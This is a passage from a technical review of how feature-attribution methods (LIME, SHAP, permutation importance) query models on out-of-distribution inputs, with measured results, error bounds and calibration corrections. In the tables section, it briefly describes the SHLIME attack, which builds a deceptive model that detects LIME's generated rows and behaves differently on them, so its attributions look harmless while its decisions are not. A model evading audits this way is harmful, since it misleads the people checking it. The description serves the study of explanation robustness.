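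## What shares have been measured?

Few published studies measure OOD shares. Most report average scores or test whole batches, and images have received more attention than tables or text.

### The hermitry ratio

In 2021, Ras, Çallı and van Gerven introduced the hermitry ratio to evaluate attribution methods by the share of their generated inputs that are OOD. They applied it to occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP and Anchors (which looks for a small set of features that is enough to keep the prediction the same), using three networks and three ImageNet classes. Most of LIME's inputs were OOD, while most of occlusion's were not.

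The likely reason is that the two methods change different amounts of the image. A 20-by-20-pixel square covers 4% of a 100-by-100-pixel image, whereas LIME removes about half of the superpixels on average. The comparison can't confirm this, because the methods also remove areas of different shapes.

The ranking of methods is more useful than the exact counts, because the counts cover only three of ImageNet's thousand classes and depend on the threshold. Every method's share is lower if the reference region holds 99% of real images instead of 95%. The ranking could also be misleading if the detector catches LIME's scattered patches more easily than occlusion's single square. That would exaggerate the gap between the two methods, and correcting for it would require a separate detection rate for each method.

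### Portraits with half their segments missing

To see what the filler alone does, one has to hold the method fixed. Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, did this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They were testing a version of LIME that uses generated images, and they measured the usual fillers for comparison:

1. They took 5,000 validation portraits, scaled to 64 by 64 pixels, and divided each into segments.
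2. They made 20 altered copies of each portrait per filler, with each segment switched off at a rate of one half.
3. They passed the copies through a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA and recorded the penultimate-layer outputs.
4. They computed each copy's Mahalanobis score, using Gaussians fitted to 30,000 training portraits.

Here a higher score means that an image is further from the training data.

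| Images | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Real validation portraits | 413 |
| Segments filled with their own mean colour | 423 |
| Segments blurred | 496 |
| Segments painted grey | 611 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles | 640 |
| Segments painted black | 717 |
| Gaussian noise | 1,388 |

By this measure, a portrait with half its segments blacked out resembles a portrait less than a photograph of a frog or a lorry does. Making the segments grey instead of black increases the resemblance only slightly.

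Ademi and colleagues set no threshold, so they report scores rather than the share of images that fall outside the distribution. An average of 496 for blurred portraits is compatible with almost any share. Suppose that real scores follow a bell curve around 413, that the threshold is the score that 5% of real portraits exceed, and that every blurred copy scores close to 496. If the real scores have a standard deviation of 30, the threshold is about 462 and all the copies are above it, but with a standard deviation of 100, the threshold is about 578 and none are. The same average would result if 27% of the copies scored 717 and the rest scored 413. Calculating a share from this experiment would only require setting a threshold from the validation portraits and counting the copies above it.

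The score of 423 for mean-colour filling seems too low, because a portrait with flat colour in half its segments does not look like a photograph. The model that Ademi and colleagues explain predicts hair colour, a task that probably depends mostly on the average colour of a segment. If the detector's network learned the same task, it would probably not be very sensitive to missing texture. The low score may therefore reflect this insensitivity rather than the realism of the copies. Unusually low scores do not prove realism either, since images from one of the generative samplers averaged 398, below real portraits.

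Ademi and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map of 500 altered copies and 500 training portraits for each filler. The blacked-out copies formed a separate group, while the blurred and mean-filled ones were only slightly displaced. The map uses the same network's outputs, so it misses the same differences and isn't independent confirmation.

### Time series under three measures

Changing the detector can reverse the ranking of fillers. Zheng and colleagues compared four ways of filling the masked parts of a time series on four synthetic datasets with 50 to 200 time steps and one to four variables. The fillers were zeros, means, noise drawn from the dataset's distribution, and the output of TimeX++, their own explanation method, which trains a network to produce realistic series.

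The first row for each dataset gives the average log density under a kernel density estimate, where higher values mean a closer match to the data. The other two measures are KL divergence (an average log ratio between two densities) and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Lower values of both mean a closer match.

| Dataset | Measure | Zeros | Means | Noise | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | Log density | −37 | −37 | −54 | −29 |
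| | KL divergence | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.289 | 0.096 |
| | MMD | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| SeqComb-UV | Log density | −90 | −83 | −100 | −58 |
| | KL divergence | 0.399 | 0.325 | 0.498 | 0.060 |
| | MMD | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.009 | 0.078 |
| SeqComb-MV | Log density | −257 | −230 | −260 | −191 |
| | KL divergence | 0.739 | 0.455 | 0.721 | 0.038 |
| | MMD | 0.248 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| LowVar | Log density | −432 | −429 | −474 | −426 |
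| | KL divergence | 0.597 | 0.571 | 0.976 | 0.538 |
| | MMD | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.104 | 0.073 |

Noise ranks last by log density on every dataset. By MMD, it ranks ahead of zeros and means on three of the four, and on SeqComb-UV its MMD is much lower than that of TimeX++. Zheng and colleagues conclude that TimeX++ has much lower MMD than conventional masking, but if noise counts as conventional, that holds on only three datasets.

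As with the half-masked records, filling with zeros or means moves a series towards the dense centre of the data, but the filled series vary too little as a group. Filling with noise preserves more of the variation, which improves the MMD score, but the individual series are less plausible because the noise doesn't follow on from the neighbouring time steps.

None of these numbers is a share, and the comparison has no row for held-out real series, so it is hard to know whether a log density of −58 is normal or alarming. The log densities can't be compared across datasets because they add up over all the values in a series, and a FreqShapes series has 50 values while a SeqComb-MV series has 800. They also depend on the units. Doubling the scale of the FreqShapes data would lower every log density by about 35, twice the gap between zeros and noise.

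### Tables: separation without a share

For tables, the available results mostly concern whether real and generated rows can be told apart. *SHLIME* (2025) applied principal component analysis to a mix of real rows and rows generated by LIME, and the two groups were clearly distinct in the resulting plot. The purpose was to build a deceptive model that behaves differently on real and generated rows, which only requires knowing which rows are generated.

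The attack also trains a classifier called "is_OOD", but its output doesn't give a usable share because its training labels mark every generated row as OOD unless it overlaps with the real data. If overlap means an exact match, a table with continuous features will have almost none, so nearly 100% of generated rows get the label however realistic they are. That percentage reflects where the rows came from, not how many lie outside a reference region.

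### Text

According to *Double Trouble* (2021), LIME's altered copies of a text lose 50% of their tokens on average, which often leaves serious grammatical errors. Leave-one-out, which the same paper describes, deletes one token at a time, so a 20-word sentence loses one word instead of about ten. *LIME-LLM* (2026), which uses a language model to fill the gaps, calls LIME's text inputs "broken". Most of LIME's altered copies probably fall outside a reasonable reference region for English, but the 50% figure measures deleted tokens, not the share of copies that are OOD.

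*A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* comes closest to measuring a percentage. It used LIME to explain a classifier of newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. For each of 717 test posts, the study compared LIME's altered copies with the most similar training posts, using an MMD test at the 5% level. The test found a difference for 417 posts when the sample size was 2, and for all 717 when it was 20 or more. The study also tested 188 ImageNet images against random images of the same predicted class and found a difference for every one, at sample sizes from 50 to 500.

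The 100% is the share of explained posts whose copies, as a batch, differ from similar real posts. That share could be this high even if very few individual copies were OOD. Copies of one post can contain only words from that post, so they vary differently from a set of separate posts, and the test can detect that difference even if every copy reads well.

A language model could serve as a detector for text because it assigns a probability to any sequence of words, but deleting words creates the same kind of problem as filling in means. Suppose each word in a 20-word sentence has a probability of 1/50. If LIME deletes ten words and each remaining word becomes ten times less likely, the damaged text is still about ten million times as probable as the original because it is shorter. Using the average log probability per word avoids this, provided the threshold comes from real texts of similar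 length.

### What drives the results

The filler clearly matters. In the portrait experiment, the average ranged from 423 to 717 across fillers, even though the images, the rate of removal and the detector stayed the same. The amount altered probably matters about as much, judging by LIME and occlusion, but an experiment that varied only the number of missing segments would be more convincing.

None of these studies varied only the correlation between features. A calculation using the earlier height and arm-span example and its 95% region gives an idea of the effect. It compares shuffling arm spans between people with replacing every arm span with the average.

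| Correlation | Outside after shuffling | Outside after mean filling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 46% | 29% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 73% |

Both procedures alter one of two features, yet the share ranges from 1% to 82%. Correlation has a larger effect than the filler in this example, and the share rises fastest when the correlation is already high. An analyst therefore can't assume that a share measured on one table holds for another, even with the same attribution method and settings. Images are a difficult case because neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated.

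Mean filling has the lower share in every row, even though it gives everyone the same arm span, which makes the batch less realistic. The time-series results show the same conflict. A detector that checks inputs one at a time tends to favour constant fillers, while a batch measure tends to favour noise or shuffled values.

### Figures that can't be compared

Mahalanobis scores from different networks may be on different scales, because a score depends on how many outputs the network's layer has and how they vary. The portrait score of 611 for grey segments is therefore informative only when compared with the same network's scores for real images.

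The MMD figures are even less comparable. They stay below 0.25 in the time-series table, while the LIME study reports values as high as 87 for newsgroup posts. The LIME study's figures grow with the sample size, so this gap doesn't show that its texts are hundreds of times further from real data. Its ImageNet value is 6.56 with 50 samples and 65.32 with 500, almost exactly ten times as much. The study treats the ImageNet shift as the larger of its two cases, but the reported MMD between generated and real inputs is higher for the newsgroup posts at every matching sample size. With 100 samples, it is 24.77 for posts and 13.16 for images. These values don't settle which shift is worse, because the similarity between two posts and the similarity between two photographs are different quantities.

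## Why do attribution scores depend on inputs outside the data?

An OOD share measures how often a method queries the model outside the data, but not how much those queries change the scores. In the census example, such queries can reverse an explanation. Suppose a second model swaps the first model's outputs for the two impossible combinations of marital status and relationship, and marginal sampling is used to explain both models' predictions for the same never-married person who lives outside a family.

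| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Output for married, husband | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Output for never married, not in family | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Output for married, not in family (impossible) | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Output for never married, husband (impossible) | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Shapley score for marital status | −0.1625 | −0.0375 |
| Shapley score for relationship | −0.0375 | −0.1625 |

The two models give the same output on every training and test record, yet one model's explanation attributes the prediction mostly to marital status and the other's mostly to the relationship feature. The two features' LIME scores, about −0.32 and −0.07, are also swapped between the models.

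Frye and colleagues show that this freedom exists whenever the features obey some constraint, such as two columns that always match. Adding any multiple of that constraint to a model leaves its output on real data unchanged. Marginal sampling creates inputs that break the constraint, so the resulting models get different scores. Researchers call a group of models with similar predictions on given data a Rashomon set, and *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that such models can still behave differently on other data.

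### From the share to the value function

The OOD share limits how far two such models can disagree about a coalition. Let $f$ and $g$ be models with identical outputs inside the reference region and outputs that differ by at most $B$ outside it. Under marginal sampling, the difference between their value functions is

$$v_f(S) - v_g(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}) - g(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

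Splices inside the region contribute nothing to this average. A fraction $r(S)$ of the splices lies outside, and each of those contributes at most $B$, so

$$|v_f(S) - v_g(S)| \le r(S)\,B.$$

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves a more general version that also lets the models differ slightly inside the region. If they differ there by at most $\varepsilon$, the limit becomes $(1 - r(S))\,\varepsilon + r(S)\,B$. With a share of 0.89, a gap of 0.01 inside the region and a gap of 0.5 outside, the limit is 0.446, nearly all of it from the splices outside the region.

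### From the value function to the score

A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between coalitions, so the limit carries over:

$$|\phi_i^f - \phi_i^g| \le B \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[r(S \cup \{i\}) + r(S)\bigr].$$

The two shares in the bracket are added because the models can disagree in opposite directions on the two coalitions. The weights sum to 1, so no score can differ between the models by more than $2B$.

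Take the person whose height and arm span are both two standard deviations above average. Keeping either measurement and drawing the other from the population gives a share of 0.89, as calculated earlier. The empty coalition uses whole real records, 5% of which lie outside the 95% region by design, and the full coalition is the person, who lies inside. The score for height can therefore differ by up to

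$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.89 + 0.05) + (0 + 0.89)\bigr]B = 0.915\,B.$$

If the outputs are probabilities and the models differ by up to 0.2 outside the region, their scores for height could differ by as much as 0.18. This is a worst case calculated from the example's shares, not a measured error. The actual difference depends on how the models' outputs differ across the inputs outside the region.

| Where the first model's output is higher or lower by $B$ outside the region | Change in height score | Change in arm-span score |
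|---|---|---|
| Higher when the height is exactly this person's, lower otherwise | +0.915 B | −0.865 B |
| Higher when height exceeds arm span, lower otherwise | +0.87 B | −0.87 B |
| Higher everywhere | −0.025 B | −0.025 B |

The first pattern reaches the limit, but no ordinary training procedure would produce a model that treats one exact height differently. The second is more plausible and changes the scores almost as much. In the census example, the limit is half of $B$, or 0.125, and swapping the two impossible outputs changes each score by exactly that amount.

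Lin and colleagues also bound the change in all the scores together, using the largest gap between the models at any input. For $d$ features, the length of the vector of score changes is at most $2\sqrt{d}$ times that gap, or $2.83\,B$ here. Using the shares lowers the bound to $1.26\,B$. Lin and colleagues warn that their worst-case bounds are often too conservative, and so is the share-based bound.

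Other attribution methods have similar limits. An occlusion score compares the original image with one masked image, so if the masked image is outside the region, the score can change by the full $B$. For permutation importance, suppose the two models' losses differ by at most $L$ outside the region. About 5% of the records are outside before arm spans are shuffled and 46% are outside afterward, so the two models' scores can differ by up to $0.51\,L$. With squared error, $L$ can be very large.

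Taufiq and colleagues describe a model that matches the true relationship everywhere in the data and has no training or test error, yet its Shapley values can differ drastically from those of the true relationship. Someone can also deliberately build a model whose attributions look harmless even though its decisions on real inputs are harmful.

### Why the sum gives no warning

The rule that Shapley scores add up to the right total, called efficiency or completeness, might seem to offer a check on them. With two features, however, adding the scores gives

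$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\varnothing).$$

The values of the two mixed coalitions cancel when the scores are added, because each raises one score by exactly as much as it lowers the other. The sum depends only on the output for the explained record and the average output over real records, so a correct sum gives no information about the model's outputs on splices. In the worst case above, the two scores change by $0.915B$ and $-0.865B$, while their sum changes by only $0.05B$.

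A house-price example from Borgonovo and colleagues shows how strange individual scores can get. They fitted a linear regression with pairwise interaction terms to the Boston housing data, which have 506 records and 13 features. The regression explained about 92% of the variance in held-out prices, more than the neural network and the random forest they also tested. Prices are in thousands of dollars and average about 22.5.

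For one house, with a real value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), the tax rate got a SHAP score of 448. The other 12 features had to contribute about −464, because SHAP scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline, which here is 6.0 − 22.5 = −16.5. Some of the predictions used to compute the tax rate's score were near −1,000, a price of minus one million dollars.

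The likely causes are correlated features and interaction terms. In these data, tax rates are strongly correlated with access to radial highways, whose own scores went as low as −400 for some houses. A regression can give two correlated features large, opposing effects that nearly cancel on real records. Marginal sampling pairs one house's tax rate with another's highway access, so the effects no longer cancel, and the interaction terms magnify the mismatch.

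### Outliers that splicing creates

These examples involve models that extrapolate badly, but splices can also ruin an explanation when the model handles them sensibly. Frye and colleagues tested this with artificial data for which the correct explanation is known:

1. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1.
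2. The remaining 1% are outliers, whose first five features are readings of the opposite value.
3. They trained an isolation forest to detect the outliers, and it classified every point correctly.
4. They computed Shapley values for the outliers with marginal and with conditional sampling, drawing directly from the known distributions.
5. They counted an explanation as correct only if the first five features received the five largest scores.

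They repeated this at several noise levels, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.15. With marginal sampling, the explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional sampling had a much lower error rate at every noise level. In one example, the seventh feature, which was normal, scored higher than three of the five features that made the point an outlier.

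Splicing causes this by creating new outliers. Suppose an outlier has five features near 1 and fifteen normal features near 0. If a coalition keeps eight of the normal features, splicing fills in the other twelve from a background record. About half of the background records have all their features near 1, so about half of the splices combine eight values near 0 with twelve near 1. The forest flags these splices, and the normal features get part of the credit. Conditional sampling would usually fill in the missing features with values near 0, and the forest would not flag the result.

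The forest correctly flagged the spliced records, since a record with eight zeros and twelve ones is an outlier, but those records did not help explain the original point. Frye and colleagues' explanation, uncontrolled model behaviour outside the data, therefore seems wrong here.

The error rates probably overstate the practical damage, because an explanation counts as wrong even if the fifth and sixth features are nearly tied and swap places. A random ranking would put the right five features on top only once in 15,504 attempts, so getting a third of the explanations right is still far better than chance. However, the features were unusually easy to separate, and the model was perfect on real data. An analyst with a real dataset would also have no correct answers to check the explanations against.

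Problems also appeared in real data when Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to tell older from younger abalone, a type of sea snail, from eight features, including four weights and three lengths. The weights and lengths are so closely related that almost any splice describes an animal that could not exist. Frye and colleagues averaged the Shapley values over the dataset so that each score represents a feature's share of the model's accuracy. Marginal sampling gave one feature a large negative score, as if the model would do better without it, while conditional sampling gave no negative scores.

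### Permutation importance and extrapolation

Hooker and Mentch tested how much the damage to permutation importance depends on the type of model. They simulated ten features between 0 and 1 and an outcome that is a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five features have a weight of 1, and the other weights range from 0 to 1.5. In one version all the features are independent, and in the other the first two have a correlation of 0.9. They trained models on 2,000 records and averaged the results over 50 simulations.

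With independent features, random forests, neural networks and linear regressions all ranked the features correctly. When the first two features were correlated, all three kinds of model were tested on equally unrealistic records, but only linear regression still ranked the features correctly. The more flexible models, the forests and neural networks, ranked the first two features above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a higher weight of 1.2. Hooker and Mentch prove that a feature's expected permutation score in linear regression depends only on its fitted weight and its spread, whatever the correlations.

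They traced the forests' errors with a simpler simulation, in which the outcome depends only on feature 1, but feature 2 tends to rise and fall with feature 1. A tree predicts by averaging the outcomes of the training records in the same leaf, a box-shaped part of the input space. Because the features are correlated, some trees split on feature 2 instead, which works well enough on real data. Shuffling then creates a record with a low feature 1 and a high feature 2, in a corner with no training data. The leaves that cover this corner may contain records where both features are low or both are high. The prediction therefore rises with feature 2, and the forest appears to rely on a feature that has no effect on the outcome.

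Neural networks make errors outside the data for a different reason. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data from the same simulation, and the networks' predictions varied much more in the empty corners than along the diagonal where the data lay. This variation increases the error after shuffling, which makes correlated features look more important.

The result for neural networks may depend on how they are trained. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation with different software, shuffling again inflated the random forest's scores for the correlated features, but the neural network's scores, like the linear regression's, stayed close to those for independent features. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations with up to 5,000 records, larger samples removed the ranking error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

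In a later version of the paper, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) separate this error from the question of how to define importance. Shuffling one of two correlated features ignores their relationship even if the true function is known, and whether that is appropriate depends on what the analyst wants to know. Extrapolation adds a bias when the analyst uses a trained model to learn about that function. They distinguish this aim from an audit, which only describes how a given model behaves. The bias can matter when researchers repeatedly drop the lowest-ranked feature, because they may keep two correlated features and discard stronger predictors.

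### How much of the gap is extrapolation?

One possible way to measure the bias is to compare ordinary permutation scores with scores that restrict shuffling to plausible values. In the Boston regression, shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the mean squared error by about 220. This made the model less accurate than predicting the average price for every house, which would give an error of only 84. With a restricted shuffle, Borgonovo and colleagues got a score of 0.72.

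Removing extrapolation doesn't account for all of that drop. The restricted score measures only the information in a feature that the other features don't supply, so it falls when features are correlated, even for a perfect model. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) argues that such scores can substantially underestimate importance for this reason. In the ten-feature simulation, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the true restricted score from 0.167 to 0.033, a factor of five. The Boston score fell by a factor of about 300, so extrapolation probably accounts for most of the difference there.

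The same caution applies to Hooker and Mentch's example of hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its values without retraining the random forest, but low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. The data also include a "feels like" temperature, from which a new forest can recover much of the missing information, so temperature could lose its rank even without extrapolation.

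Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a more direct test for extrapolation in random forests. Before training, they add a column of random numbers, which is certain to be unrelated to everything else. They then shuffle each feature and measure how far the shuffled records are from the training records in the same leaves. Distances larger than those from shuffling the random column suggest that the forest is extrapolating.

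In their simulations, features with a correlation of 0.75 had inflated scores and the wrong ranking, and the test detected the problem. At a correlation of 0.25, the scores were barely inflated and the ranking was right. These judgements are based on restricted permutation scores as the truth, so some differences in definition are counted as errors. The test also loses power as features are added, because distances become more alike, and it already performed poorly with far fewer features than the thousands typical of genetic data.

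### Disagreement between ordinary models

The bound contains $B$, which an analyst usually doesn't know. The analyst can estimate it roughly by training several models and comparing their outputs on the generated inputs, though models of the same type may make the same mistake.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings for pairs of models that predict the same label, using 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. Models of the same type usually agreed well, but tree-based models agreed much less with linear ones.

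This doesn't measure the effect of OOD inputs, because two models that both predict "yes" can do so with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99, so their outputs differ on real data as well. Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to interactions between features, which trees can represent and linear models cannot.

OOD inputs do cause a problem for one step of the paper's theory, the claim that two tree-based models whose predictions converge to the same function on the data distribution must also converge to the same SHAP values. With marginal sampling, this doesn't follow if the features are dependent. The two census models agree perfectly on the data distribution, but their scores still differ no matter how many records are drawn from it.

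### When a high share does little harm

A high share matters little if the pattern the model learned also holds outside the data. Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of height and arm span, and a linear regression has estimated the weights accurately. Its output for a tall person with short arms will be close to the true value even if the data contain no such person. But it is hard to know whether a pattern holds outside the data, because by definition there are no real records to check it against.

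A limited range of outputs also helps reduce the effect of extrapolation on attribution scores. A regression forest averages training outcomes, so it can't predict a price of −1,000 if no house in the training data had a negative price. In the Boston data, Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation affected the forest's scores much less than the other models' scores. The neural network's scores were also less affected overall than the linear regression's, although the network's permutation score for highway access was about 300% higher with ordinary shuffling than with restricted shuffling.

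OOD inputs may also have too little weight to change the scores much. With 12 features, each coalition of six has a weight of 1/5,544 in any Shapley score. If 100 of the 924 coalitions of six produce only OOD splices and all other coalitions stay inside the region, no score can differ by more than 0.018 $B$.

A low weight on an impossible record is less reassuring in LIME. Suppose an analyst narrows LIME's kernel in the census example until every generated record except exact copies of the explained person has a tiny weight. The score for marital status then approaches 0.05 − 0.35 = −0.30, which depends entirely on an impossible record. LIME has to compare the person with someone who differs only in marital status, and because the data contain no such person, the impossible record is the only comparison available, however small its weight.

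Errors can also cancel. If a model adds the same amount $B$ to its output for every input outside the region, each of the tall person's scores changes by only 0.025 $B$, although the shares are as high as in the worst case. This is because the mixed coalitions for height and arm span have equal errors, and the Shapley formula subtracts one from the other. Random errors also tend to average out over many splices, but neighbouring inputs often share the same extrapolation error, which more splices from the same empty corner will not remove.

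### When a low share is not enough

A few extreme outputs can dominate an average. If 2% of a coalition's splices are outside the region and the model predicts a price of −1,000 for them, they lower the coalition's value by about 20, which is nearly the average house price in the Boston data. A low share of outside splices limits the effect only if $B$ is limited too.

Avoiding OOD inputs doesn't guarantee a sound score either. Taufiq and colleagues point out that conditional sampling can give similar scores to two correlated features when the model uses only one. For the earlier census model that doesn't use relationship, conditional sampling produces no impossible inputs but still gives each of the never-married person's two features a score of −0.10.

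Marginal sampling correctly gives marital status the whole −0.20, even though half of the splices in each mixed coalition are impossible. The conditional scores measure what can be inferred about the prediction from each feature, which is the same for both features because either one determines the other. The conditional scores have the lower OOD share, but they would mislead an analyst who wants to know which inputs the model uses.

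## What do models output on masked inputs?

Masking tends to push a trained network's predictions towards a few particular classes, whatever the input shows, an effect called missingness bias. This makes the network's outputs more predictable than a bound on how far attribution scores can move assumes, because the bound has to allow for any output outside the reference region.

### Missingness bias

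The term "missingness bias" comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022), which tested networks on ImageNet photographs with some 16-by-16-pixel patches removed. When patches were blacked out, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, shifted towards predicting unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph covered in black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the network was probably classifying the mask. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. With a quarter of the image removed, its predictions had little to do with the original class.

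This made LIME's scores depend on the filler. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50's predictions with eight filler colours, and the top-ranked patches agreed across colours barely more than random rankings would.

A vision transformer (ViT) splits an image into patches, called tokens, and can drop the masked ones instead of filling them in. When tokens were dropped, a small ViT usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) found the same contrast with ResNet-50.

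Medical models have the same bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan in which a ViT correctly detected a tumour. When irrelevant parts of the scan were blacked out, the ViT classified it as healthy, although the tumour was still visible. An attribution method would give those irrelevant parts credit for the diagnosis.

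They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class. If $q_k$ is the fraction of clean inputs that it assigns to class $k$, and $q'_k$ is the fraction of masked inputs, then

$$\text{missingness bias} = \sum_k q'_k \log\frac{q'_k}{q_k}.$$

This is the KL divergence between the two sets of class frequencies, which is zero if masking leaves the frequencies unchanged. Sridhar and colleagues measured it on eight medical datasets, using a ViT for images, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for exam questions and XGBoost for tables. They masked between none and about nine tenths of the features, replacing them with black patches, a placeholder word or feature means.

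| Dataset | Uncorrected | Built-in handling of missing features | Retrained on masked inputs | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.027 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (tissue images) | 0.187 | 0.154 | 0.022 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.027 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |
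| PhysioNet (patient records) | 0.117 | 0.081 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
| CTG (fetal heart monitoring) | 0.106 | 0.285 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

If a model predicts its two classes equally often on clean inputs, a bias of 0.118 means that masking shifts the split to 74:26, and a bias of 0.0074 means a shift to 56:44.

Built-in handling of missing features helped much less than the ImageNet results suggest. Making the ViT ignore masked patches slightly increased the bias on brain scans, and XGBoost's own support for missing values more than doubled it on two of the three tables. XGBoost learns which direction to send missing values at each split from examples in its training data, so if no values were missing there, the direction is arbitrary.

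The measure misses errors that cancel, so a model that swapped "tumour" and "healthy" on every masked scan would score zero if the two classes were equally common. It can also penalise sensible predictions. If 60% of patients are healthy and every feature is masked, the best guess is "healthy" for everyone, which gives a bias of 0.51.

### How MCal corrects the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues' correction, MCal, leaves the model alone and changes only its outputs. It takes the logits $z$ that the model computes for a masked input and replaces them with

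$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are chosen so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's own prediction on the clean one. For four classes this takes only 20 parameters. The training objective (cross-entropy) is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution, and it took at most five seconds in their tests. Because the bias depends on how much is masked, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate.

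This can work because a wrong prediction may still contain useful information. Suppose that after masking, the logit for "tumour" is about 1 below the logit for "healthy" on scans with tumours, and about 5 below it on healthy scans. The model classifies every scan as healthy, but adding 3 to the "tumour" logit separates the two groups. If the gap were 3 for both groups, no correction to the outputs could separate them.

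MCal reduced the bias by at least 93% on every dataset. Retraining was the only method that did better, and only on brain scans. The comparison favours MCal somewhat, because it used a separate correction for each masking rate while a single retrained model handled all of them. When MCal used a single correction for all masking rates, it usually did worse than retraining.

The evidence that attributions improve is weaker. On brain scans, Sridhar and colleagues kept only the features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest and measured how far the model's confidence in its original prediction fell. The drop was smaller with MCal, but MCal is trained to reproduce the original prediction from masked scans, so the drop would probably shrink even if the features were ranked at random. In selected examples, LIME also assigned less importance to patches at the border of the scan, where tumours are unlikely,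 which is encouraging but anecdotal.

### Calibration and the value of a feature

Masking can also distort a model's confidence without changing the predicted class. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that outcomes it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) analyzed how miscalibration caused by masking affects explanations.

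They start with the value of a coalition $S$ for the model's overall performance, $v(S)$, which is how much the average cross-entropy loss falls when the model sees the features in $S$ instead of a fully masked input. Their main theorem splits this value into three parts:

$$v(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_Y \,\|\, f_\varnothing\bigr) + I\bigl(f_S, Y\bigr) - \mathrm{CE}\bigl(f_S\bigr).$$

Here $f_\varnothing$ is the output on a fully masked input, $f_S$ is the output when only $S$ is visible, and $Y$ is the true class. The first term is the gap between the fully masked output and the true class frequencies, $P_Y$. The second is the mutual information between the output and the true class. The third is the calibration error, which is the average KL divergence between the true class probabilities given the output and the output itself.

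The calibration error can make a useful feature look harmful. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5 when everything is masked. With one feature visible, it predicts the right class 80% of the time but always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.99. The output carries 0.19 nats of information, but the calibration error is 0.43 nats, so the feature's value is −0.24. If the model gave its predicted class a probability of 0.8 instead, the value would be 0.19.

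A second theorem concerns explanations of single predictions, such as LIME or Shapley scores. Let $\phi$ be the scores for $d$ features, $\phi^*$ the scores that a perfectly calibrated model would get, and $\mathrm{CE}_{\max}$ the largest calibration error over all coalitions. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert \phi - \phi^*\rVert^2 \le 2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8\log(1/\delta)}.$$

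This bound is too loose to be useful. At 95% confidence the last term alone is 4.9, but Shapley scores for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the left-hand side can never exceed 4. The last term also does not shrink as calibration improves. The case for recalibrating single explanations therefore rests on experiments.

### ReCalX

Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, adjusts the model's confidence according to how much of the input is masked:

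1. Divide the possible masking rates, from 0% to 100%, into bins, for example ten of equal width.
2. Take 200 validation inputs with known classes and make ten randomly masked copies of each per bin.
3. Run the model on the 2,000 copies in a bin, and find the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss against the true classes when the logits are divided by $T$.
4. When computing an explanation, divide the logits for each masked input by the temperature for its bin.

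A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. In the earlier example, a temperature of about 3.3 turns 99% into 80%.

The table gives the largest calibration error over all masking rates for four ImageNet models, with zeros as the filler. Standard temperature scaling fits one temperature to unmasked images.

| Model | Uncorrected | Standard temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
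| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

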